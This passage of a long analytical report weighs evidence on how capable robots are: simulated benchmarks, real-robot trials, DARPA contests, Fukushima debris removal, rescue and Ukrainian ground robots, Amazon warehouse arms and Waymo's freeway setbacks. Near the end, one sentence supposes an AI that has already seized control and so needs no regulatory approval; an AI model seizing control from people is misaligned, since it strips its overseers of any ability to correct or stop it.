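Fast-WAM almost stopped working when scenes were randomised, but recovered completely once it was trained on both clean and randomised scenes. This training also included eleven times as many demonstrations, which would help in any case. However, its score rose by 90 points in randomised scenes and only 14 in clean ones, so most of the recovery probably came from the variety of scenes.

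Such results are encouraging for places whose variations engineers can anticipate. A warehouse operator who knows that the lighting changes and the bins fill up can include both in the training data. But RoboTwin's randomised test scenes are no longer unfamiliar to a model trained on 500 randomised demonstrations per task. For unstructured environments, the clean-only results may be the better guide to how a model performs in conditions missing from its training data.

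Broad pretraining reduces the drop in success when scenes are randomised. Fast-WAM and AHA-WAM, the two models that did worst, had no pretraining on physical actions. Such pretraining raised CogACT2's success rate by only 3.5 percentage points in clean scenes, but by 35 points in randomised ones, from 39% to 74%. The pretraining data came from public sources, and Liang and colleagues did not tailor any of it to the benchmark.

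Nearly all recent models succeed on 97% to 99% of the tasks in LIBERO, an older simulated benchmark, so it hardly distinguishes between them. Two newer versions, LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Pro, change the scenes and tasks. CogACT2 scores 99.4% on the original, 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus and 63.2% on LIBERO-Pro. OpenWAM-α scores nearly the same as CogACT2 on the original, but 69.2% on LIBERO-Plus and 56.3% on LIBERO-Pro.

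Robot models can also score well on a benchmark without reliably following instructions. Liang and colleagues built RoboTwin-Instr, which changes the instruction but keeps the scene the same. CogACT2 chose the right action every time and picked out the named object in 82.5% of trials. When the instruction specified a stacking order, it succeeded in only 10.8% of trials, and none of the nine models in the comparison did better than 14.2%. Most of these models, which had mixed training, score around 90% on the ordinary RoboTwin tasks. They seem to have learned what people usually do with the objects in a scene better than they have learned to follow instructions.

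RoboDojo, which appeared in July 2026, gives by far the lowest scores. In the simulated tests that Liang and colleagues report, success rates range from 3.0% for LingBot-VLA to 32.3% for VPP2. CogACT2, a much smaller model than VPP2, scores 26.5%. LingBot-VLA reaches 87% in RoboTwin's randomised scenes after mixed training. Even with partial credit for progress, VPP2 scores only 39.3 on RoboDojo. These results don't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty, but they show that a score in the nineties on one benchmark guarantees little on another.

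### Familiar and unfamiliar objects on one robot

Liang and colleagues also tested four models on the same real two-armed robot, after fine-tuning them on identical data. In one task, the robot had to pick up an object and put it in a specified place. In a harder version, it had to pass the object from one hand to the other before putting it down. The familiar condition used objects from the fine-tuning data in new combinations and positions, while the unfamiliar condition used objects and tablecloths that were not in that data. Whole-task success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

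| Model | Pick and place, familiar | Pick and place, unfamiliar | With handover, familiar | With handover, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| StarVLA-π | 73.3 | 26.7 | 60.0 | 13.3 |
| InternW0-Δ | 83.3 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 26.7 |
| CogACT2 | 93.3 | 60.0 | 90.0 | 46.7 |

Every model did worse with unfamiliar objects. CogACT2's failure rate rose from 7% to 40% on the simpler task and from 10% to 53% on the harder one, where the handover was the weakest step. The robot was still in its usual workplace, and its training for these skills included about 14,700 demonstrations with more than 100 objects. Moving a robot to a new home changes its surroundings as well as the objects it handles.

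The exact percentages deserve little weight. All the results with unfamiliar objects are multiples of one-fifteenth, which implies 15 trials each. Seven successes in 15 are compatible with a true rate between about 25% and 70%. Liang and colleagues also ran the comparison themselves, and their own model came first. A rival team might have got better results from π0.5. The drop from familiar to unfamiliar objects is more reliable than the ranking of the models, because it appears for all four models in both tasks.

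### Steep progress or a long way to go

People who expect capable robots soon can point to the rapid rise in success rates on RoboDojo. π0.5, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2025, succeeds on 7% of its tasks, while VPP2, from October 2026, succeeds on 32%. Pretraining on data about human behaviour seems to help even with movements that engineers find very hard to teach. With dexterous robot hands, CogACT2 unscrewed bottle caps in 53% of trials and picked up playing cards in 60%, while the version without pretraining never succeeded at either.

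Figure also has some evidence that more data would keep helping. It trained four models on portions of Index, its dataset of human behaviour, doubling the amount of data each time and keeping model size and later training fixed. With each doubling, the models became more accurate at predicting the robot's next movement. The improvement was so regular that the result of the largest run could be predicted from the three smaller runs with an error of 0.54% of the total change. Language models improved along similar curves for years. According to 腾讯科技, Index is growing by about 35 minutes of recordings every second. At that rate it would add about 50,000 hours a day, five times the total amount of robot demonstrations CogACT2 trained on.

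Sceptics can reply that a rising success rate makes progress look faster than it is. Pretraining on Index multiplied Helix 2.5's success rate by six but only roughly halved its failure rate, from 91% to 44%. Reaching 1% would take another five or six halvings. At a 44% failure rate, if a person needs two minutes to fold four towels and five minutes to sort out a failed attempt, Helix 2.5 would save no labour.

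CogACT2's results on the real robot also give the sceptics some support. Pretraining reduced the failure rate on the simpler task from 33% to 7% with familiar objects, but only from 53% to 40% with unfamiliar ones. In simulation, by contrast, pretraining helped much more in the randomised scenes. There were too few real trials to settle the matter.

Figure's curve measures errors in predicted movements rather than completed chores, so it doesn't settle the question either. A model can get better at predicting the next movement while still failing whenever a quilt catches on the bedframe. The most useful missing evidence is therefore the whole-task success rate in unfamiliar homes at each dataset size. If every doubling of the data halved the failures, Helix 2.5 would need six doublings, or 64 times as much data, to cut its failure rate from 44% to below 1%. If every doubling removed a third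 of the failures, it would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much data. If every doubling removed only a tenth, it would need 36, and no company could collect that much data.

Separate results for each home would also help, because retrying can correct random slips but would do little if most failures occurred in a few homes or on one kind of bed.

Sunday's results are the strongest evidence for rapid progress, but they only cover folding clothes. If the company could teach Memo to load a dishwasher and make a bed with similar reliability and much less data than folding required, it would be reasonable to expect a general household robot within years. But if every chore needed its own large set of demonstrations and months of practice, robots would become reliable at one job at a time, and the many small jobs that people do only occasionally would come last.

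Figure and Sunday tested their own robots and chose the homes and the measures of success. Zhao complains that outsiders rarely know how many attempts lie behind a robot video, and Sunday has proposed a reporting standard, Solve, under which a company would state which tasks its robot can do, in what surroundings, and how much extra training or human help it needs in a new place. A better test would let someone outside the company choose the homes and supply the objects the robot handles, such as towels.

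## Robots in disasters and war zones

A disaster such as an earthquake tests robots under conditions that no company can arrange in its own favour, and rescuers can't prepare the site. Floor plans no longer match a collapsed building, and concrete blocks radio signals, often after the power and phone network have already failed. A robot that gets stuck may never be recovered. Rescuers still have strong reasons to use any robot that works, even a slow one with clumsy hands, because the alternative is to send people into a structure that may collapse on them.

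Disaster sites are also harder for robots than the environments most of the forecasts depend on. Binder's self-expanding economy needs robots that can work in mines and on building sites, but not in collapsed buildings. Failure in rubble is therefore weak evidence against an industrial explosion, though routine success there would strongly suggest that robots could cope almost anywhere.

### Two DARPA contests

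The meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011 prompted DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, to organise the DARPA Robotics Challenge. At the finals in California in June 2015, 23 teams each had an hour to get a robot through eight tasks: driving a vehicle, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall, doing a surprise task, crossing rubble and climbing stairs. Three teams completed all eight. The winner, from the South Korean institute KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds with a humanoid that could kneel and roll on wheels, which made balancing much easier.

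Many of the other robots fell, some while getting out of the car or opening the door, and only Carnegie Mellon University's CHIMP got up again by itself. Human operators guided the robots over a link that DARPA deliberately interrupted once the robots were indoors, so they had to work alone for short stretches. But in one respect the course was more like a prepared workplace than a disaster, because the teams knew seven of the eight tasks in advance and had rehearsed them for months.

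DARPA's Subterranean Challenge was a harder test of autonomy but required much less manipulation. In the September 2021 final, eight teams had an hour to find 40 objects, such as phones, backpacks and heated mannequins, in a course of tunnels, rooms and caves inside a former mine in Kentucky. Only one person per team could communicate with the robots, and radio did not reach most of the course, so the robots explored, drew maps and recognised objects largely on their own. The human supervisor set priorities and checked the finds. CERBERUS, an international team, and Australia's CSIRO Data61 each scored 23 of the 40, and CERBERUS won on a tie-break.

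A team got credit for finding an object if it reported the position to within five metres. That is accurate enough to tell rescuers where to dig, but an error of one centimetre might make a robot knock over a glass, and five metres is 500 times that. The robots also did not have to lift or repair anything. So by 2021 robots could search an unfamiliar mine with little help, but no contest had yet shown that they could do manual work there.

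### Melted fuel at Fukushima

Machines have so far removed about 0.9 grams of melted fuel debris at Fukushima, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). The three damaged reactors contain an estimated 880 tonnes of this debris, a mixture of fuel and metal that melted and then solidified, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel debris removal from Fukushima reactors delayed*, so roughly a billionth of it has been removed.

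The 0.9 grams came from Unit 2 in two samples, taken in November 2024 and April 2025. The second weighed 0.187 grams, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO releases initial analysis of Fukushima-2 fuel debris sample* (2025). Workers pushed the collecting device into the reactor with a series of pipes. Nuclear Engineering International reports that they called off the first attempt, in August 2024, because five of the pipes were in the wrong order. The next month, two of the device's cameras stopped working.

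The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), is now using a 22-metre, 4.6-tonne robotic arm that enters the reactor's containment vessel through an opening with only 10 to 20 millimetres to spare. TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026) describes problems that arose before the arm entered the vessel. Some of the cameras tolerated less radiation than their manufacturer had specified, and TEPCO couldn't get spares. The substitutes won't survive the planned dose either, so operators will have to replace them during the work, using a second, two-armed robot. Earlier in 2026, water in a connector interrupted communications (TEPCO, 2026). In July, the brake on one of the arm's joints would not release, and the joint needed a new motor.

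In February, TEPCO's *Outline of Decommissioning, Contaminated Water and Treated Water Management* (2026) still gave summer as the likely start, but the arm did not go in until 2 October. It will spend about half a year scanning the interior and cutting away rails and cables with water jets, and TEPCO expects it to collect several grams of debris in 2027. At Unit 3, a device for delivering small drones into the reactor got stuck in a pipe in December 2025 when its wheels caught on a step.

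A more intelligent controller would have prevented few of these failures. An AI might have noticed from a photograph that the pipes were in the wrong order, and might have steered the drone carrier more carefully. But it could not have released a jammed brake or protected a camera from the radiation in Unit 2, which reaches about 70 grays an hour, enough to give a person a fatal dose in about five minutes.

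Other work at the same plant has gone much better. Since June 2026, operators have used remote-controlled cranes to lift spent fuel out of a storage pool in the Unit 2 building. *Fuel Removal at Fukushima Reactor Going Smoothly* (2026) reports that the workers in charge say the job is going smoothly. Radiation around the pool is also high, though much lower than inside the reactor. But this building escaped the explosions that wrecked its neighbours, and the fuel is still in separate assemblies of known shape and weight. The operators had also practised repeatedly on near-identical dummies, which can't be made for a lump of melted fuel that nobody has seen.

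In May 2026 an underwater robot finished a 14-month job gathering radioactive sandbags from a flooded basement. According to TEPCO's May 2026 progress report, some bags remain in a corner and in an area with obstructions, where the robot could not easily work.

To deal with the melted fuel, TEPCO is making the reactor more predictable before machines do much in it. Engineers develop the robotic arm's movements on full-sized models and save them as programs, which operators run from a control room while watching camera images and a virtual model. The arm's scans will then help engineers design the next machine. This careful work takes years, and it transfers badly to other reactors because each one melted differently.

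TEPCO expects full-scale removal of the melted fuel to begin at Unit 3 in fiscal 2037 at the earliest, after 12 to 15 years of preparation. It still aims to finish decommissioning the plant by 2051, although Toyoshi Fuketa, who oversees the work for a state-backed body, says in Adnkronos' *15 Years On* (2026) that he thought that date difficult from the beginning. To remove 880 tonnes in the 14 years between those dates, machines would have to bring out about 170 kilograms every day.

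### Snake robots in collapsed buildings

Carnegie Mellon University's snake robots are slender, jointed machines that have a camera at the front and can crawl into gaps too narrow for a person. Their latest deployment followed two earthquakes that struck northern Venezuela on 24 June 2026 and killed more than 5,000 people. The university's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela* reports that its team searched several sites in the coastal city of La Guaira over three days from 30 June to 3 July but found no survivors. Darwin Mick, a member of the university's Biorobotics Lab, operated the robot remotely while rescue workers and residents watched the camera images, and he repaired it when equipment failed.

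That result is very weak evidence of how well the robot can find people. *Robots to the rescue* (Allen, 2025) gives 72 hours as the critical period for finding survivors, and the robot arrived six days after the earthquakes. Suppose the team searched five sites, each with a 5% chance that someone inside was still alive. Even a perfect robot would have found no survivors 77% of the time ($0.95^5 \approx 0.77$).

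An empty search can still be useful, because rescuers have many more ruins than crews. Beatriz Gonzalez, the Venezuelan living in Atlanta who asked the team to come, said that rescuers knew people were missing but did not know where in the debris to concentrate. Let $p$ be the chance that a survivor is in a particular building and $d$ the chance that a search would find that person. If the search finds nobody, the chance that someone is there falls to

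$$p' = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

With $p$ at 20% and $d$ at 80%, the chance that a survivor is there falls to about 5% after a search finds no one, and a crew would do better to dig elsewhere. But if the search would find a survivor only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 15%, and giving up on the building could be a terrible mistake. A robot's camera can show whether anyone is in the hollow the robot has crawled into, but it can't see behind the next slab, so the value of an empty search depends on how much of the site the robot can examine.

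Dogs and microphones have an advantage in rubble, because smell and sound get through it much better than light does. Matt Travers, who operated Carnegie Mellon's robot after the 2017 Mexico City earthquake, told IEEE Spectrum that his team learned this there. Over three days with the team, a group of Red Cross workers used their main listening equipment twice and the robot once. The robot found no survivors, but it did better than the nearest alternative, a camera on a stick, which can't go round a corner. The rescuers most wanted a microphone and speaker on the robot, so that they could listen from deep inside a building.

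Drones can cover far more ground but mostly capture the outside of structures. In Venezuela they filmed the destruction, and a local company used them to make 3D models of three old bridges so that engineers could check for damage. Commercial UAV News found no public report of a drone directly locating a survivor there. According to Carnegie Mellon, nearly 6,500 people were rescued in all. To free a person pinned under concrete, rescuers have to shore up the slab, cut through it, treat the injuries and carry the patient out, none of which snake robots or drones do.

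Organisation and money seem to have limited these robots as much as technology did. After Mexico City, Howie Choset, who heads the lab, said the robot was nearly worn out and that he hoped to get it onto a list so rescuers would think of it sooner next time. Nine years later, the lab went to Venezuela because Gonzalez had searched the internet for help and found an article about the 2017 deployment. Within 24 hours of her message, the team and its robots were in Miami, waiting for a flight.

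A European and Japanese project called CURSOR has had similar trouble. Between 2019 and 2023 it built small two-wheeled robots that drones can drop onto rubble. The robots carry microphones and a chemical sensor that can distinguish living people from dead ones. The developers have received hundreds of requests to buy them, according to Allen, but in 2025 the robots were still prototypes and the team was looking for funds. Large earthquakes are rare in any one place, so a rescue service would have to pay for equipment that might go unused for a decade.

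### Ground robots in Ukraine

In Ukraine, robots work in dangerous and unprepared places every day. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* reports that the defence ministry counted 203,019 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots between January and November 2026. The monthly number rose from 7,511 to 31,769 over that period. The robots carry food, water and ammunition to the front and bring wounded soldiers back, on routes where attack drones target anything that moves.

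These figures come from one side in a war, though units log each mission in a shared computer system and specialists verify the results. Farr (2026), in *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second*, notes that units can exchange points from verified missions for equipment, which gives them a reason to record every success. The total covers only completed missions, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

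The units that use the robots most rely on them heavily for supply and evacuation. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* quotes a colonel who said robots handle 70% of his brigade's front-line supplies. Farr mentions a regiment where the share is up to 90%, and a brigade that reports using robots for all its battlefield evacuations.

Kyiv's State Emergency Service also has a team of trained operators who send robots into burning or unstable sites after missile strikes, for example to lift wrecked cars out of the way. Its head, Inna Kovtun, describes robots as a support tool and is convinced they will never replace people, according to UNITED24 Media's *5 Robots That Help Save Your Life After a Russian Strike*.

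Almost all of this work is teleoperated. The chief executive of Ark Robotics, a manufacturer, estimates that at most 1% of the systems in combat are truly autonomous. Farr takes this estimate from Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, and adds that each additional drone generally needs another operator. Engineers designed early ground robots to be controlled from two to five kilometres away, but supply routes now run to 15 or 20 kilometres, so a mission can depend on hours of unbroken connection.

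Running these vehicles must take many people. One soldier told the Lowy Institute that a single vehicle had made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, or nearly five hours per trip. If that were typical, the missions in November would have taken about 156,000 hours of driving. At 200 hours a month each, that is full-time work for roughly 800 people, not counting those who load, repair and recover the vehicles. A photograph from November shows soldiers helping a robot that had driven into sand. Another machine reportedly stayed at a front-line position for 45 days but needed maintenance and fresh supplies every 48 hours, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*.

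Teleoperation can nevertheless save labour. If a vehicle carries 200 kilograms and a soldier on foot carries 25, one operator does the work of eight porters. As with a lorry, this saving comes from the vehicle's size and not from any intelligence in it. The greater benefit is that the operator is somewhere safer. The residual human share still includes all the driving, and an economy that ran this way would need a driver for every machine.

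Ukraine's ground robots suffer heavy losses, although no overall loss rate is public. The roads to the city of Kostyantynivka are littered with destroyed ones, according to CEPA's *Ukraine’s Drone War Comes Down to Earth*. In autumn 2025, it took seven robots to retrieve one badly wounded soldier who had been stranded for 33 days. Mines, drones and gunfire destroyed six of them, and the seventh was damaged but completed the 64-kilometre journey, according to PoliticsGeo's *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War*.

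Extreme rescues are unusual, but purchases give a rough upper limit on the average loss rate per mission. President Zelensky ordered the army to field at least 50,000 ground robots in 2026, the Milwaukee Independent reports. Even if all 50,000 had arrived by the end of November and all had been lost, that would be about one loss for every four recorded missions. The real rate is presumably much lower.

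More figures exist for Russia's robots, but they conflict. Vivdych (2026) points out in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that Ukraine's drone units claim to have hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026, while the Ukrainian General Staff's tally since 2022 is only 3,213. Some of the difference may come from robots that survived a hit or were hit more than once. We can't calculate a loss rate from either number without knowing how many missions the robots made.

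In war, a robot that survives only a few dozen trips is worth buying because the alternative is to risk a soldier, though it would fail commercially almost anywhere else. Ukraine has therefore been able to use unreliable machines in huge numbers and improve them as it goes. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* describes a move from one-off experiments to thousands of vehicles in two years. In earthquake rescue, it also makes sense to lose robots rather than risk people, but far fewer robots are used.

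### Few machines and human drivers

The scarcity of robots in the rubble of La Guaira is weaker evidence that they are useless in disasters than it first appears, because ground robots were also rare in war until Ukraine's army ordered thousands of them. Money might not do as much for rescue, though. Ukraine's vehicles mostly drive and carry loads, and the robots in the Subterranean Challenge mostly drove and looked, whereas getting someone out from under a slab takes force and touch. No government has bought 50,000 robots for that job, so nobody knows how much a sustained effort would achieve.

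These deployments provide even less evidence about AI. People steered the robots in Venezuela and Mexico City and nearly all of those in Ukraine, and at Fukushima they supervise programs that engineers tested beforehand. The deployments test bodies, radio links and organisation under a human controller, but show little about what an advanced AI could do with the same machines. A human driver's performance gives some idea of what a robot's body can do, but the driver sees through only a few cameras and loses control whenever the signal drops. An AI on board would need no signal, could monitor every sensor at once and would not tire on a 12-hour journey.

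The contest results are also limited by their age, since the robots of 2015 and 2021 came before today's robot foundation models. The humanoids that fell over in doorways are poor evidence about current ones, which can outrun Usain Bolt. Repeating the 2015 course with current robots, no operators and unannounced tasks would cost little by the industry's standards and would be much more informative than another sprint.

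Fukushima may test whether capable AI brings capable robots within a few years. Japan plans to use robots under autonomous AI control to help clear the plant, and its economy ministry intends to budget about 400 billion yen for the effort, according to Kim (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*. The robots may include drones that survey the buildings and arms that cut up pipes. If capable robots do arrive that soon, TEPCO should be able to shorten its 12 to 15 years of preparation considerably. But the 2037 date depends on more than robotics. As of March 2026, TEPCO had not yet decided how to manage the debris after removing it.

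## From demonstration to working deployment

Armies and rescue services sometimes use robots that barely work, because otherwise they would have to risk a life. A warehouse can usually hire another person instead, so a robot there has to do the work more cheaply than people do, including the cost of its failures. Robots have often taken years to reach that point after a convincing video demonstration.

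### Five stages of readiness

Epoch AI's survey grades tasks by how far the best robot has progressed. Rivière and Denain picked 14 tasks that matter economically, use skills that would be valuable in other work, and have enough evidence to judge. For each task they looked at reliability, speed, cost and transfer. They included robots of any shape but excluded scripted and teleoperated machines, which make up the large majority of industrial robots in use.

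| Stage | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling flat-pack furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills work, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in lab | Most of the skills work fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting parcels on a conveyor, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
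| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a large building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use has proven economic value and meets safety and quality standards | Picking and placing varied goods, surveying underwater |

All three navigation tasks (carrying a person, delivering food and surveying underwater) have reached at least a pilot, but only one of the eleven tasks that mainly involve handling objects has. The closest thing to a demonstration of furniture assembly was a robot in Berkeley that positioned planks of a single type, fitted with special handles, while a person drove all the screws.

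Epoch AI also mentions that Caterpillar and Komatsu have put thousands of self-driving haul trucks to work in remote mines, where they run continuously with little human oversight. This deployment matters more to the growth forecasts than any of the 14 tasks. But the trucks only drive, and a mine also needs people or machines to drill, blast and repair.

Developers publish few failure rates, so Epoch AI often infers a robot's reliability from the fact that customers keep using it. It estimates in this way that underwater vehicles are well above 99% reliable. The inference is shaky, because customers might also keep a robot that fails one trip in ten if they can just send it out again.

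Some tasks have advanced since the survey. Laundry has probably reached the pilot stage, now that Sunday's robot Memo has folded clothes in 20 customers' homes. Industrial laundries were already further along with simple items. Epoch AI reports that DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% passed the quality check. *Sereact’s two-armed robots start sorting Zalando returns in Europe* (Popa, 2026) reports that robots have begun sorting clothes returned to the online shop Zalando in warehouses in Germany and Poland. The chief executive of Sereact, which makes the robots, calls returns the hardest manipulation problem in fashion logistics.

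Robots have made less progress on cooking and rubbish. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has peeled vegetables and taken out a bin bag, two of the steps that Epoch AI found missing or incomplete, but peeling vegetables is only a small part of cooking a meal.

### Amazon's million robots and few arms

Amazon calls itself the world's largest operator of mobile robots. It has more than a million robots, but only thousands of them are arms that can pick up goods or parcels, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). Most of the others carry things. In 2012 the company bought Kiva, whose robots slid under whole shelves and brought them to a worker, so no robot had to grasp individual items.

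Grasping took much longer. Amazon ran public contests from 2015 to 2017 in which robots moved assorted products between shelves and containers. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) reports that the best robot in 2015 handled about 30 items an hour and failed 16% of the time, while a person could do a harder version of the job at about 400 an hour with almost no errors. The 2016 winner handled about 100 an hour, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016).

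By 2025 Amazon had a robot that put goods onto its shelves as fast and as densely as people do. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) reports that it stowed more than 500,000 items in a working warehouse. Getting from 30 items an hour to human speed took about ten years, in a building where one company controls the shelves, the lighting and the software.

Half a million stows is also a small number compared with the more than 14 billion that Amazon's workers do each year, which is 28,000 times as many. Each group of three robots also has a person who takes the items out of crates, checks them for damage and feeds them to the robots. If each robot does only as much work as a human stower, this arrangement saves at most two-thirds of the labour, even if the robots never fail.

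Failures matter more when the robot has to take a particular item off the shelf. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes the Amazon system that does this. The shelves have compartments about a foot square that hold up to ten items on average, according to Amazon, with elastic bands across the front to keep them in. Between January and March 2025 the robot received 6,561 requests that Amazon's software had already selected as suitable. It gave up on 19.4% of them before reaching in, because it couldn't deal with the band or find a safe way to pick up the item. It tried 5,157 and succeeded 4,690 times. That is 90.9% of its attempts but only 71.5% of the requests, as Huxiu points out.

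These results are well below the reliability of over 99%, and possibly 99.9%, that roboticists interviewed by Epoch AI described for such warehouse deployments. The roboticists may have been describing easier jobs, such as unloading cardboard boxes, and Vulcan has probably improved since its first months. But Epoch AI itself describes the task as requiring more than 99% reliability, and by that standard its "production" grade for picking varied goods looks generous.

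Those failures do little harm because a person is already working at the next station. If a rejected item takes someone as long to pick as any other, people still do about 28.5% of the picking work. The shelf also has to make an extra trip, which can add to congestion on the warehouse floor. Vulcan concentrates on the highest and lowest compartments, which saves workers from climbing ladders. Amazon expects to more than double the number of robot arms it has in 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027.

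Amazon's Robin arms have lifted more than two billion parcels from piles, although in a 2023 test the better of two control methods still failed about once in 16 grasps. A missed parcel presumably stays in the pile for another try, but owners would soon return a household robot that broke one glass in 16.

Deployments can also end. In October 2025 Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robot arms. By February 2026 the company no longer used Blue Jay in its operations, though it kept the underlying technology, according to an update to the announcement (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*).

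In December 2026 Amazon presented FAR-1, a multimodal AI model for robotics. It beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on some visual tasks in Amazon's own evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026). Better vision would address Vulcan's biggest problem in early 2025, when more requests failed because of recognition and planning than because of failed grasps. But even if every request had reached the grasping stage, Vulcan would have completed only about 91% of them at the same grasping success rate.

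### A car plant, a home and a pavement

In a pilot at BMW, Figure's earlier humanoid, Figure 02, moved about 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, which is about eight months of full-time work for one person. That is about one part every 50 seconds. The pilot is good evidence that a humanoid can repeat one job for a long time. However, the robots worked behind added barriers, so it didn't test whether they could work among people, and the number of parts moved doesn't measure how often someone had to step in. A humanoid in a factory also has to compete with simpler machines. Lee argues that for most tasks a cheaper and more durable robot can already do 90% of the work, if a person sets the box of parts down next to it.

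According to Epoch AI, 1X sells its home robot, Neo, for $20,000 or rents it for $500 a month, and human operators help it remotely. Customers can therefore buy a household robot before the technology for household chores is ready. The arrangement makes financial sense only if the remote help is rare. If an operator costs $15 an hour, the rent pays for about an hour of help a day and leaves nothing to cover the cost of the robot.

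Epoch AI estimates that a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at around $20,000, so Neo's price is not the main obstacle. People in the industry disagree about how soon such a robot will exist. *‘I do want a robot to lift my dad’* (Shao, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses, thinks home chores are 20 to 30 years off. That looks too pessimistic for laundry, at least, given Sunday's results. It may be about right for the full range of household tasks, including helping someone into bed, which Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics hopes a robot will do for his 85-year-old father.

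Starship's wheeled delivery robot has a much easier job, carrying lunch along the pavement at about four miles an hour. Lee watched some at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but the robots were still far from everywhere. He doubts that the hardware needed any major breakthrough. He guesses that the company had to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that each delivery made little profit.

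Suppose a delivery robot earns one dollar per delivery after all other costs, but one delivery in 50 requires an employee to spend $20 worth of time retrieving it when it gets stuck. These rescues cost an average of 40 cents per delivery, which is 40% of what the robot would otherwise earn. The robot is therefore a poor business even though it succeeds 98% of the time and works well for customers.

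### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the longest public record of any robot that works in places nobody has prepared for it. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. In 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in one of its cars. Waymo started charging passengers in the Phoenix area in December 2018, usually with a safety driver on board, and opened driverless rides there to the general public in October 2020. The project therefore took about 11 years to reach a public driverless service, five of them after the ride in Austin.

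The service then grew quickly. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week. The company compared its record over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with an estimate for human drivers in similar conditions. It found 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths.

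These are Waymo's own figures. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports a less favorable comparison, with a reduction of 68% and Austin as an exception. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, adds that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so data from a few years ago may not apply to its current vehicles. Even so, a two-thirds reduction would be remarkable for a robot on public roads.

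Freeways took longer, with Waymo carrying passengers on them in California only from November 2025 and using them in five of its 13 operating areas by late 2026 (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In San Francisco, another tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but on 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. It continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

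Similar incidents in May had already led to a nationwide pause, and Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) mentions a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles in June. Waymo made changes to try to fix the problem and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but according to the regulator, its cars kept entering construction zones.

Freeways are fairly structured environments, but during roadwork a self-driving car can meet a layout that isn't on its map, marked with cones placed that morning. An excellent average record can hide a weakness in handling roadwork, because it makes up very few of the miles driven. Every car with the same software also shares the weakness. Waymo's whole fleet lost access to freeways after three of its cars misread closures, whereas police would stop only the one human driver who made that mistake.

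### Sorting the delays

These cases involve several kinds of delay, and stronger AI would help with some much more than others. The judgements in the last column are rough.

| Delay | Kind | Would stronger AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulcan gave up on a fifth of requests before reaching in | Capability | Mostly, by recognising items and planning better |
| Neo needs remote human help | Capability | Probably, if its hands are good enough |
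| Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes | Reliability | Probably, since people manage with the same cones and signs |
| Vulcan failed one attempt in eleven | Reliability | Partly, as some items may be hard for its suction cup to hold |
| People must maintain and fetch Starship's robots | Repair | Partly: fewer robots would get stuck, but wheels and motors would still wear out |
| Delivering lunch earns little | Cost | Partly: each robot would need fewer staff, but its parts would cost the same at first |
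| California bars Waymo from freeways | Regulation | Indirectly, by giving the regulator a better safety record to judge |
| Passengers expect robots to be safer than people | Demand | Slowly, as people get used to them |

Most of the long waits are for capability and reliability, which is also where stronger AI should help most. Waymo is the clearest example. A person could have driven its cars safely from the first day, so the company spent most of its first 11 years waiting for adequate software. The other delays mostly determine how fast a working robot spreads. Lee expects Waymo to need years to replace most taxi drivers even though its technology now basically works, because it still has to build cars and get permission to run them.

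A government can remove regulation quickly, unlike the other obstacles. A country that feared losing a race for industrial power might allow robots to operate under rules that California would reject, and an AI that had already seized control would not need regulatory approval.

### Do past delays predict future ones?

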